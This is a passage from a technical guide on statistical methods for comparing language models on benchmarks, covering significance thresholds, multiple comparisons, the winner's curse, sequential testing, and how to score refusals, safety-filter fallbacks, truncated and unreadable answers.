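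A threshold of 4.4 points can be too large to separate similar models. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 models with 8 billion parameters each, all tuned to follow instructions, most of which score between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. They found that 51% of the pairs are within five points of each other. With 10 or 25 items, no method could reliably rank pairs that close, so sets that small would probably be too unreliable for about half of the comparisons. Even with a thousand items, when most methods can distinguish models two points apart, 21% of the pairs are still too close to rank reliably. By the stricter standard, a hundred items could establish almost none of these differences, since most of the models score within 13 points of each other.

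Models from different size classes are easier to compare than models of similar size. According to Yauney and colleagues, when a set of a hundred items has to predict results on new questions, the gap between two models may need to be as large as five points to be trusted. About a third of the pairs among models of 6 to 8 billion parameters differ by less than five points, as do about a third of the pairs among models of around 70 billion. Only 6.9% of the pairs with one model from each class are that close.

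### Several models on one draw

Testing ten models on the same hundred questions gives 45 pairs to compare (10 × 9 / 2). If all ten are equally accurate and the evaluator tests each pair at the 5% level, the expected number of false alarms is 2.25, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. That chance would be 90% if the 45 tests were independent, but many of the pairs share a model, so false alarms tend to occur together.

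The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of pairs compared. The table shows the detectable gap on a hundred items after this correction, still with 23% of the items discordant.

| Models | Pairs | Chance of a false alarm without correction | Corrected threshold for the p-value | Detectable gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 13.4 |
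| 3 | 3 | 12% | 0.017 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 29% | 0.005 | 17.5 |
| 10 | 45 | 63% | 0.0011 | 19.7 |
| 20 | 190 | 92% | 0.00026 | 21.5 |

The detectable gap grows slowly with the number of models compared. To detect the same gap among ten models as between two, an evaluator needs 2.14 times as many items. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares 37 models as stand-ins for human survey respondents. It shows that, on a hundred items, correcting for all 666 pairs raises the detectable difference from 0.28 standard deviations to 0.48. The same proportional increase would raise a detectable gap of 13.4 points to 23.

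Like Bonferroni, Holm's method keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or below, but it finds at least as many real differences. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44, and so on. They stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and neither that pair nor any after it counts as significant.

Suppose that eight further models join A and B on the same draw, with these scores:

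| A | C | D | E | F | G | B | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 69 | 68 | 66 | 65 | 64 | 62 | 60 | 57 | 51 |

If every pair has 23 discordant items, the standard error of each gap is 4.8 points, and the eleven gaps of ten points or more are each significant on their own. The four largest are 20 points (A and J), 18 (C and J), 17 (D and J) and 15 (E and J), with p-values of 0.00003, 0.0002, 0.0004 and 0.0018. Holm's thresholds for these four are all between 0.0011 and 0.0012, so the first three gaps pass and the procedure stops at the fourth. The three differences that remain significant all involve J. A's 14-point lead over I does not remain significant. The best and worst of nine equally accurate models would differ by 14 points or more on about one draw in twelve.

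Correcting for all 45 pairs is safer than correcting for nine, even when an evaluator compares only the winner with the other nine models. *Analysis of Systems' Performance in Natural Language Processing Competitions* (2024) uses such winner-only comparisons. The evaluator picks the winner by looking at the same scores, so among ten equally accurate models, a Bonferroni correction for nine comparisons leaves a false-alarm chance of about 15%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing scores, corrects for all 36 pairs of nine models on MMLU, although only the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking are of interest. Three of those eight were not significant, even with 14,042 questions.

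On *PolyRoute*'s leaderboard of 13 systems, 55 of the 78 pairs differ significantly at the 1% level without a correction and 48 with one. No two of the five best fine-tuned systems differ significantly. Pairs of these five disagree on 3.6% of the messages on average, and the largest gap between any two is 2.8 points.

### Why the top scorer's lead shrinks

The model with the highest score on a random set of questions is good, lucky, or more often both. On a new random set it is just as good but unlikely to be as lucky, so its score and its lead tend to fall. This is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

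When ten equally accurate models answer the same hundred questions, any shift common to all ten scores leaves their ranking unchanged, so only each model's own luck separates them. That luck has a standard error of 4.8/√2, or 3.4 points. On average, the best of ten such scores is 1.54 standard errors above their mean, so the winner appears 5.2 points better than the average model and 1.8 points better than the runner-up. Because the models are equally accurate, the winner's expected lead on a new draw is zero.

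Real models differ in ability, so some of the lead remains. The scores of the ten invented models have a variance of 36.5, of which luck explains about 11.5 (3.4 squared). The remaining 68% reflects real differences, so a reasonable forecast is 68% of each observed gap. For A's nine-point lead over B, that is about six points. The forecast depends on which other models are in the test. Without J, luck explains more than half of the variance, and the forecast for A's lead falls to about four points.

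Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues measured the winner's curse on 14 benchmarks in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026). They split each benchmark's tasks in half at random 200 times, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. The top model's first score was too high by 2.38 points on average. Using only half of each benchmark exaggerates the effect by a factor of about 1.4, because luck affects scores more when there are fewer tasks.

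Their correction estimates the inflation from the results themselves:

1. Draw a random set of tasks from the results, allowing repeats, with fewer tasks than the benchmark has. For 500 tasks, the set has 268.
2. Rank the models on this set, and note how far the top model's score exceeds its score on the full benchmark.
3. Repeat a few thousand times and average the excess.
4. Multiply by √(m/N), where m is the size of the set and N the number of tasks in the benchmark, because a smaller set has more luck in it.

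Subtracting the result cut the average error for the top model from 2.38 points to 0.73. On SWE-bench Verified, this adjustment lowers the scores of the two leaders, tied at 79.2%, by 0.9 points. The top score there rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The adjustments were 0.2, 1.1 and 2.2 points on three benchmarks with 114 to 128 tasks, and 3.1 and 3.9 points on two with 50 tasks. The method can overcorrect when the winner really is far ahead, and it doesn't account for run-to-run noise.

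Even a single comparison will also tend to overstate the gap if only significant results get attention. On a hundred questions, a gap has to reach about 9.4 points to be significant. If the true gap is four points, the few samples that reach significance show an average gap of nearly 12. Lin ran into a similar problem with a subset used during development. One method gained 6.5 points on the first 200 questions but 1.7 on all 900.

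### When to stop, enlarge the draw or report a tie

If A is ahead with a p-value of 0.064, adding questions is sensible, but testing again at the 5% level raises the false-alarm rate. The rate rises from 5% to about 8% with two equally spaced looks at the data, and to 14% with five. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked the ranking 200 times as results came in. Methods designed for a single look produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs.

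Their own method lets the evaluator check the results after every item. It models a gambler who starts with one unit of money and, on every item, bets a fixed fraction of it on A beating B. If A is not the better model, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. Since nobody knows the ideal stake in advance, the method averages over five gamblers with stakes from 3% to 50%. Allowing checks at any time makes the test stricter, and A's 16 wins and 7 losses turn one unit into about 3.1, far short of 20.

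In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) check the results at a fixed number of planned points, each with a stricter threshold that keeps the total false-alarm rate at 5%. They tested this method on a thousand pairs drawn from the 50 best models on a leaderboard for models that read images. A fixed sample of 1,200 items separated 55% of the pairs. Their method separated 76%, partly because it ran more items on close pairs, up to the full 14,400. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart usually needed the whole benchmark, while pairs more than two points apart usually saved at least 60% of it. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten evaluations, also warns that close models may need almost every item.

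Two looks are enough for most comparisons that start with a hundred questions:

1. Before running anything, decide the smallest gap that would change a decision, and use it to set the size of the full draw. Put that many items in random order. With two looks, the size is 9.5 × d/gap², so a gap of five points with 23% discordant items takes about 870.
2. Run both models on the first hundred items. If the mid-p value is below 0.025, stop and report the leader. Splitting the 5% evenly between the looks is slightly stricter than necessary, but it works for draws of any size.
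3. Otherwise, run both models on the rest and test all the items together, again at 0.025.
4. Compute a 97.5% interval for the gap, which extends 2.24 standard errors to either side. If it excludes zero, report the leader. If it includes zero and lies entirely within five points either way, report a practical tie. If it does neither, report that the test did not settle the question.

A and B go to the third step because 0.064 is above 0.025. With 870 items, the interval extends 3.6 points to either side of the observed gap. A gap of six points would then show that A is better, and a gap of one point would be a practical tie. A gap of three points, with an interval from −0.6 to 6.6, would establish neither.

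The number of test questions should be based on the smallest gap that matters, because the nine-point gap observed on the first hundred questions probably overstates A's lead. If the true lead is five or six points, 215 questions would be too few.

A hundred questions alone can't establish that two models are within five points of each other, because the interval extends almost 11 points to either side. If the evaluator can't test more questions, they can report 71 against 62 with the 95% interval from −0.4 to 18.1 and say that the test did not establish a difference between the models. The data don't support calling the models equal, because the interval includes an 18-point lead for A.

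For ten models, groups reflect the uncertainty more accurately than ranks do. Xu and colleagues resample the tasks, record the range of ranks each model occupies, and put models in the same tier if their ranges overlap. This method puts 13 of the 173 systems on SWE-bench Verified in the top tier. In the invented example, the evaluator can report that A, C and D are better than J, and that the order of the others could not be determined from the questions drawn.

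## Scoring refusals and declined questions

Every calculation for A and B so far has counted a refusal as a wrong answer. B refused six items, four of which A got right, and A refused two, neither of which B got right. The four that A got right account for nearly half of its nine-point lead, so scoring refusals differently will change the gap.

### Refusals, filter blocks, fallback answers and abstentions

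A refusal can come from the model itself, which may write that it won't help with a question about toxins, or from a safety filter, a separate program that screens what users send or what the main model writes. The filter is often a small AI model called a classifier. Rewording a prompt may change whether the model itself refuses. A company can also retune the filter without changing the model, so a question to the same model may be refused in June and answered in September.

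An abstention, meaning a response such as "I don't know", is evidence about the model's knowledge, but a block by a filter is not, because the topic triggers the filter whether or not the model could have answered.

A fallback answer comes from a second model that takes over after a refusal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how this works for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but only vetted partners could use Mythos 5, and Fable 5 has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and the development of frontier AI. When one of them fires, the result depends on how the request arrived:

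- In the web, desktop and mobile apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app notifies the user.
- Through the API, the interface that other programs use, Anthropic blocks the request and returns a reason. A developer can switch on a fallback, and the response then shows that it took place.
- Some other interfaces always fall back and record the switch as a separate event.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that evaluators using the coding tool Claude Code had to search its logs to learn which model had answered. Evaluators should therefore save the name of the answering model with every response.

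Abstentions are easier to count if the answer format has a place for them. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on Australian clinical rules with an answer form that included an explicit way to decline, so a program could sort every response into correct, declined or wrong.

McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, sorted the non-answers of 15 models on 73 multiple-choice statistics questions into two groups. "No conclusion" meant the model recognised that it lacked necessary information, and "no response" meant a content filter or technical error had prevented any answer. Both scored zero, and the study reports how often each occurred. In one exam, seven questions relied on information from other questions, and some of them needed an earlier result that the prompt left out. "No conclusion" was the best possible response to those, but it scored no higher than a wrong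 guess.

An item that no model could answer from the prompt is faulty, and the evaluator should remove it for every model. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed 93 questions from Japanese healthcare licensing exams because the health ministry had withdrawn them or had published no usable answer. An item that one particular model refused is still sound, so this reason for removing it does not apply.

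### Six rules and the gaps they give

The table shows A's and B's scores under six rules for handling refusals. Under all six, B's four failed runs score zero and stay in the denominator. The fallback row assumes that a second model correctly answers one of the two items A refused and four of the six B refused.

| Rule for refusals | What the score measures | A | B | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
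| Count as wrong | How often someone who asks gets a right answer from this model | 71/100 | 62/100 | 9.0 |
| Drop from each model's own denominator | How often the model is right when it doesn't refuse | 71/98 | 62/94 | 6.5 |
| Drop for both models | Which model is better on items that neither refused | 67/92 | 62/92 | 5.4 |
| Credit chance, with ten options | What the model would score on average if it guessed instead of refusing | 71.2/100 | 62.6/100 | 8.6 |
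| Accept the fallback answer | How often a user of the whole product gets a right answer | 72/100 | 66/100 | 6.0 |
| Subtract one point per wrong answer | How useful the model is if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good | 44/100 | 34/100 | 10.0 |

When each model is scored only on the items it answers, it can raise its score by skipping hard ones. If B had also refused 28 of the items it answered wrongly, it would have 62 right out of 66, or 94%, without knowing anything more. The two models' scores also cover different items, so the McNemar test no longer applies to the gap. The evaluator can instead use a bootstrap that draws whole items, keeping both models' results together, and recomputes both denominators each time. For A and B, this gives a standard error of about 4.8 points.

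Dropping an item for both models when either refuses it restores the pairing. Of the 92 items left, A alone gets 12 right and B alone gets 7, which gives a mid-p value of 0.26 instead of 0.064. However, these items are a random draw only from the part of the benchmark that neither model refuses. How much this part shrinks as more models are added depends on whether they refuse the same items. Ten models that each refuse six items at random leave about 54 of the hundred, while ten models that all refuse the same six leave 94.

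Chance credit gives a refused item the value of a blind guess, which is 0.1 with ten options. It matters more when there are fewer options. The gap would be 8.0 points with four options and 7.0 with two. Chance credit makes sense when a model could have guessed and declined to, but it has no use on open questions, where a blind guess is almost never right.

The 95% interval for A's lead runs from −0.2 to 18.2 if refusals count as wrong and from −3.8 to 14.7 if the evaluator drops them for both models. The results don't establish that A is better under any rule in the table. But an evaluator who saw the results first could make A's lead look about two thirds larger by counting refusals as wrong instead of dropping them, so the plan should specify the rule along with the number of questions to draw.

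### Penalties for wrong answers

When a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a model that doesn't know the answer should guess, because a guess may earn a point and an abstention can't. Negative marking removes this incentive by subtracting a penalty, c, for each wrong answer while still scoring an abstention as zero.

The size of the penalty follows from how confident a user needs the model to be. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

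p × 1 − (1 − p) × c.

Answering beats abstaining if this is above zero, which means p > c/(1 + c). To put the break-even point at a chosen confidence threshold t, set t = c/(1 + c) and solve for c:

c = t/(1 − t).

A user who wants answers only when they are more likely right than wrong has a threshold t of 50%, which gives a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. A threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3, and 90% gives 9. With ten options and t = 10%, the penalty is 1/9, and a blind guess earns zero on average. If every response on a benchmark is right, wrong or declined, the 1/9 penalty ranks models in the same order as chance credit, because each score is a rescaled version of the other.

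A leads B at every threshold because it has more right answers and also fewer wrong ones (27 against 28). Two models in *AusClinBench* do change places, depending on the penalty. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 declined often, while DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 almost always answered. The figures are percentages of 136 questions for Kimi and 137 for DeepSeek:

| | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 |
|---|---|---|
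| Right | 61.8 | 69.3 |
| Wrong | 23.5 | 29.9 |
| Declined | 14.7 | 0.7 |
| Right, among questions answered | 72.4 | 69.9 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 38.2 | 39.4 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −8.8 | −20.4 |

DeepSeek's model scores higher if a declined question counts as wrong, but Kimi K2.6 scores higher if each model is graded only on the questions it answered. With negative marking, the two tie when a wrong answer loses about 1.2 points, a penalty that makes answering worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 54%. A clinic that would rather have no answer than one with a 40% chance of being wrong should therefore prefer Kimi. However, the 95% intervals for the two accuracies overlap widely (53.4 to 69.5 and 61.2 to 76.4), so the models might tie at a quite different penalty on another set of questions.

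The prompt should state the penalty, because a model can't adapt to a rule it hasn't seen. If the prompt omits the penalty, negative marking still measures how useful the answers are to a user with that threshold, but it doesn't fairly test whether the model can judge its own confidence.

Epstein also publishes a chance-adjusted score, which is easy to mistake for negative marking. It averages (correct − chance)/(1 − chance) over the questions, where "correct" is 1 or 0 and "chance" is the probability that a random guess is right. A wrong answer therefore scores −chance/(1 − chance), which is the penalty above with t set to the chance level. A declined question also counts as incorrect, so it gets the same score. The adjustment removes the average gain from guessing but gives a model no reason to decline.

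### Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 under different rules

In June 2026, Vals AI, an independent company that tests models on public and private benchmarks, found that Fable 5 refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions that the company ran it with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the company also published scores that count every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, that score was 55.56%, and the model's rank fell from second to 94th.

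Opus 4.8 supplied the right answers to 37.6% of the questions (93.18% minus 55.56%), so Fable 5 refused at least that many. It refused at most 44.4%, because it answered 55.56% correctly. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore between 89% and 100%. Anthropic measured 94.1% for Mythos 5, the same model without Fable's extra classifiers. So 55.56% measures what a user gets from Fable 5 alone, 93.18% what a user gets with the fallback switched on, and 94.1% what the underlying model can do.

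Vals AI ran Claude Fable 5.1, the version released in September, with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives these scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | Fallback answers accepted | Fallback-assisted tasks count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| SRE Bench | 22.90 | 10.69 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02 | 79.03 |
| Vals Index (a composite) | 67.87 | 66.85 |
| Legal Research Bench | 55.29 | 54.33 |
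| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 6.67 | 5.83 |

SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running, which overlaps with cybersecurity. Fallback models took part in 195 of the 262 SRE Bench tasks. The published score of 22.90% corresponds to 60 solved tasks. Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone (42%), and 32 of the 195 assisted tasks were solved (16%). Dropping the assisted tasks would raise the score to 42%, while counting them as failures would lower it to 11%. The published margin is 2.60 points, so the choice of scoring rule affects the result far more than sampling error does.

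The gap between 42% and 16% doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is much better than its fallback models, because the 67 tasks may be easier than the refused ones. An evaluator can check this by running another model on the same 67 tasks, which drops the refused tasks for both models.

*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes a comparison of this kind by the Agents' Last Exam team, whose test consists of long multi-step tasks with checkable outcomes. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks that it completed without a fallback, against 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. On tasks diverted to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. Overall, Fable 5 with its fallback passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. These figures don't quite fit the article's estimate that about 35% of tasks were refused, because 22.8% and 17.6% average to 22.0% only if about 15% of the tasks were diverted.

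Artificial Analysis accepted the fallback answers and published only the blended result. Its launch-day post on Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a score of 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, the highest of any model, with fallbacks on about 8% of tasks. Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, more than seven points ahead of Opus 4.8. The fallback rate on that test was 9%.

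A blended score understates the gap between a model and its own fallback. Opus 4.8 produces both scores on the refused questions, so any difference there is run-to-run noise. If a model refuses a share r of the questions, the blended gap is about (1 − r) times the gap on the rest. The effect is small on Humanity's Last Exam, where a blended gap of seven points corresponds to 7.7 points on the 91% of questions that Fable 5 answered. On SRE Bench, where r is 74%, a 20-point gap on the tasks handled without the fallback would appear as about five.

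A fallback can begin partway through a long agent task. Anthropic ran five attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, and in 20.9% of Fable 5's 445 trials, Opus 4.8 took over the rest of the trial after a refusal. Fable 5 scored 84.3% with this help, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 alone. Some of the successful trials were therefore the work of two models, and no rule can credit them cleanly to one. Counting them as failures, as Vals AI does in its stricter scores, gives a lower limit for what Fable 5 would have scored if no filter had interrupted it.

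Anthropic published no separate Fable 5 score for ProgramBench because the benchmark requires a model to rebuild a program from its compiled form, which the cybersecurity classifiers block.

### How later safeguards changed the scores

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it had retrained the biology classifier to allow everyday health questions and biology lessons. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across the company's products. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a fallback model, which by then had changed from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

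The 85% refers to questions from Anthropic's customers, which are easier and more often medical than those in GPQA, so it can't be used to correct the June score. Vals AI's September results still suggest a large improvement. The company doesn't list GPQA among the affected benchmarks, and it says the largest drop was 12 points, on SRE Bench, whereas GPQA's drop in June was 38 points. Refusals remained frequent on tasks close to biology or cybersecurity.

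The change of fallback model can also affect blended scores. If Opus 5 solves more of the refused tasks than Opus 4.8, Fable's published score rises even though Fable hasn't changed. Blended scores are therefore comparable over time only if the filter and the fallback model both stay the same.

The problem remains with Fable 5.2, released in November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable keeps strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model. Artificial Analysis lists Fable 5.2 as "Max, Default Fallback" and ranks it first of 74 models with a score of 65. That rank is for Fable 5.2 together with its fallback, so it is the right figure for a customer who will use the product in the same way, but it doesn't settle how Fable 5.2 alone compares with a model that answers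 every question itself.

### Refusals cluster by subject

Fable 5's fallback rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam. On GDPval-AA, a benchmark of workplace tasks, it was 2%, according to a second launch-day post by Artificial Analysis (2026). Refusals also vary by subject within a benchmark. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity, so the number of refusals in a random draw depends on how many questions it includes from those subjects.

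Suppose that B's refusals all come from one filtered subject, which makes up 6% of a large benchmark, and that B refuses every item in it. A random draw of 100 items contains 6 from that subject on average, and between 2 and 11 on about 97% of draws. If B would have got 66% of the filtered items right, as it does on the rest, its refusals lower its score by about six points more on a draw with 11 filtered items than on a draw with 2. A answers most of these items, so the gap between the models also changes by several points.

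If refusals count as wrong, the paired interval already accounts for chance variation in how many questions come from the filtered subject, because the two models' scores can differ on questions that only B refuses. Stratifying the draw in proportion to subject size removes this variation, because every sample of a hundred then includes six questions from that subject. This lowers the standard error of B's score by about 5%, more than stratifying usually does.

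The gain from stratifying grows quickly with the number of refusals. If Fable 5 refused 40% of GPQA Diamond in June, a simple draw of a hundred would usually have contained between 33 and 47 refused questions. Those questions score zero under the strict rule, and the model answers nearly all the others correctly, so nearly all the variation in the score comes from the number of refused questions drawn. Stratifying the draw into refused and answered topics would cut the standard error by more than half. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the benchmark's subject labels won't match the filter's boundaries exactly.

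Clustering also limits what the evaluator can conclude after dropping refused items. If B refuses only the biology questions, the remaining 92 items can't show which model is better at biology, so a reader who cares about biology needs to see the refusals broken down by subject.

### One denominator or separate columns

The main argument for counting every drawn question for every model is that no model can then raise its score by choosing which questions to answer. This also keeps the comparison paired and lets anyone who knows the size of the draw check a published score by converting the percentage back into a count. Xun and colleagues follow this principle when they compute accuracies for 21 models on the same 12,484 questions, split by whether they include images, after removing faulty questions for every model.

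The objection to a fixed denominator is that it scores an honest "I don't know" the same as a confident mistake. This matters in *JMed48k*, which ran each question that had images a second time without them to measure how much the models relied on the images. Models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family sometimes declined to answer without the images. When Xun and colleagues forced them to guess, the results confirmed that the models were uncertain. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a model that guesses blindly on these questions will sometimes be right, so it appears to cope better without the images than a model that declines to answer.

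Epstein keeps declined questions in the denominator for accuracy and reports declines and confident errors in separate columns. Confident errors are questions the model answered wrongly instead of declining. Their rate is the benchmark's main safety measure because a clinical product can pass a declined question to a human, but nobody is alerted to a confident error.

Separate columns also have weaknesses. A model that declined every question would have a confident-error rate of zero. Each decline takes up the time of the person who takes over, and the columns don't show how many declines are worth one avoided error. The decline rate can also depend on the test set-up. Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 20.4% of the questions in *AusClinBench*, more than any other model, but Epstein ran it through a Claude Code subscription and warns that this may have added instructions that account for part of the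 rate. A low decline rate can mean that a model answers questions it should decline. On five vaccination questions for which the official guideline gives no directive, 82% of the models' answers stated one anyway.

For a comparison of two models on a hundred questions, the fixed denominator is the better basis for the headline gap, because the paired interval and the McNemar test depend on it. The columns are easy to add, and with them a reader can apply any penalty. For A and B, the evaluator would publish "A: 71 right, 27 wrong, 2 refused" and "B: 62 right, 28 wrong, 6 refused, 4 failed runs", and would list any abstentions separately from refusals. A reader can recompute the gap from these totals under four of the six rules. Dropping refused items for both models also requires the item-by-item results, and accepting fallback answers requires the second model's results on the refused items.

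An evaluator who uses a fallback model to answer declined questions should report three scores together: the blended score, the score with fallback answers counted as failures, and the fallback model's own score on the same hundred questions. The evaluator should also record the date, the interface and the fallback model's name, because a company can change its filters between two runs of the same test.

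## Scoring cut-off, blank and unreadable answers

Refusals are easy to recognise, but the 27 items marked wrong for A and the 28 marked wrong for B may also include responses that stopped before the answer, responses in which the scoring program found no answer, and right answers that it marked wrong. A score depends on up to four steps: the model must finish within a token limit, a program must extract the answer, the program compares it with the reference answer, and sometimes a second language model acts as judge. Errors occur at each step, and the error rates differ between models.

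### The token limit

To control costs, evaluators cap the number of tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) in each response, and a response that reaches the cap stops there. Prompts usually ask for the answer after the reasoning, so a cut-off response is usually missing its answer.

In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) gave three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models the same 150 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. The Qwen models hit the limit without giving an answer in 49 of 450 responses (10.9%), and the DeepSeek models did so in 5 of 300 (1.7%). No model ran out of tokens on 150 multiple-choice science questions. When Yang and Hou raised the DeepSeek models' limit to 8,192 tokens, all five unfinished responses reached an answer, and three were right. They did not run the Qwen models on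 MATH with the higher limit.

Much higher limits can still cut responses off. *ATLAS* (2025), a benchmark of about 800 hard science problems, allowed 32,768 tokens, and these shares of responses hit the limit:

| Model | Cut off |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | 0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 2.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking | 8.2% |
| Grok 4 | 10.4% |

Doubling the limit raised the scores of the five models retested by 0.8 to 2.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro had led o3 by 1.5 points, but the two tied at 36.6% under the higher limit. Some of these gains are probably run-to-run noise, since o3 gained 2.8 points although the lower limit had cut off only 1.6% of its responses.

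A shared token limit puts a model that writes long responses at a disadvantage to a terser one. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran successive OpenAI models on a hundred olympiad mathematics problems, 50 times each, without a limit. GPT-5.4 wrote 7,653 tokens per response on average and GPT-5.5 wrote 3,705. A limit of 4,000 would have cut off more than half of GPT-5.4's responses and fewer than half of GPT-5.5's. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so the same limit allows different amounts of text, and many count a model's hidden reasoning towards the limit.

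A tight shared token limit is a fair test of which model solves more problems within that limit. An evaluator who wants to know which model solves more problems regardless of length should set the limit so high that hardly any response reaches it, and report how many did. Most interfaces return the reason a response ended, which makes the count easy.

Suppose five of B's wrong answers hit the limit and none of A's did. If B would have got three of the five right with a higher limit, as the DeepSeek models did, its score would rise to 65 and the gap would shrink from nine points to six. Rerunning only those five gives B a second attempt at them, which may finish simply because it happens to be shorter. It is cleaner to rerun all hundred items for both models at the higher limit or, where the software allows it, to let the model continue its unfinished text.

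### Finding the answer in the text

Most scoring programs search a finished response for a set phrase. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tells the model to end with "the answer is (X)" and looks for that phrase. If the search fails, it looks for "Answer: X", and if that fails too, it picks one of the options at random.

Looser rules find more answers, including some that the model never gave. *ABCD* (2026), which adapts these rules, describes another one from MMLU-Pro's evaluation code that takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J. Under that rule, the refusal "I can't help with that" would count as choosing option I.

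Developers also write their own answer-extraction rules for the same benchmark, so two published MMLU-Pro scores may come from different rules. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of small language models, describes an MMLU-Pro parser that first checks whether any of the last five lines begins with a letter such as "A." or "B)", and then looks for "answer is (X)". If a model discusses the options line by line before writing "The answer is (C)", this parser could pick up the letter of a rejected option.

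Some evaluators use a language model for the difficult cases. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) uses pattern matching first and a small Qwen model where that fails. Such a model needs checking as well. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024) tested extraction methods against more than a thousand hand-checked responses and found that a rule-based script was right 95% of the time and ChatGPT 66%. Newer models are surely better at this, but with only a hundred questions, an evaluator can quickly read every response that the main pattern failed to match.

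The share of unreadable responses differs even between models from the same company. Lundy, Raman and Leyton-Brown (2026), in *QuickScope*, asked two small OpenAI models to put the final answer in a marked box. On a set of economics questions, their program could not read 7.8% of GPT-5 mini's responses and 1.2% of GPT-5.4 nano's. On grid puzzles, the figures were 9.3% and 5.2%. Lundy and colleagues count unreadable responses as correct because their program searches for hard questions and would otherwise seek out formatting failures. In an accuracy comparison, counting the unreadable economics responses as right instead of wrong would move the gap between the two models by 6.6 percentage points.

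A stricter output format can nearly eliminate unreadable answers. *ATLAS* asks for answers in JSON, a structured format that programs can read directly. Five of the six models in the table above never produced unreadable JSON, and the sixth did so in 0.08% of responses.

### Filling the blank with a random guess

As a last resort, MMLU-Pro's scoring picks a random option for an unreadable response, which can add points the model didn't earn. The questions have 9.47 options on average, and 83% have ten, so a random guess is right about 11% of the time. If ten of a model's hundred responses are unreadable, the rule adds 1.1 points on average compared with counting them as wrong. The gain is zero about 31% of the time and three points or more about 9% of the time. On questions with four options, the average gain would be 2.5 points.

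If B had ten unreadable responses and A none, replacing them with random guesses would narrow the gap by 1.1 points on average. It would also add noise to the paired comparison, since a lucky guess can create or remove a discordant item without providing evidence about either model.

*Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) awards 0.25 points for an invalid answer to a four-option question, which gives the same average as random guessing without the random variation. The paper's rationale is that its unusual prompts, more than the models, caused the invalid answers. Its conclusions held when invalid answers counted as wrong. On a benchmark with normal prompts, this credit would reward a model that ignores the requested format.

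When comparing two models, it is simpler to count unreadable responses as wrong and report how many there were. Readers who prefer to give credit for chance can then add it. An evaluator checking a published MMLU-Pro score should use the publisher's rule, including its random guesses for unreadable responses.

### Strict and loose readings

Xu and Wu studied what happens when a company has to move its software from one commercial model to the next because the vendor retires the old one. They ran GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 questions, 50 times per question and model, and sorted every response into one of six categories:

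- correct
- wrong
- format failure
- refusal
- truncation, where the response stopped at a length limit
- API error, where the vendor's interface returned an error instead of a response

They leave API errors out of the denominator and report them separately, but count refusals, format failures and truncations as failures of the model. No API errors or truncations remained in their results, because they retried each failed request until it succeeded and set no token limit.

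Format failures mattered most on IFBench, a set of 300 prompts that tests whether models follow precise instructions. Its official checking program gives two readings of each response. The strict reading applies every check to the text as it stands, while the loose reading repeats the checks after a fixed set of changes to surface formatting. A response that passes only the loose reading is a format failure. The results, in percent, were:

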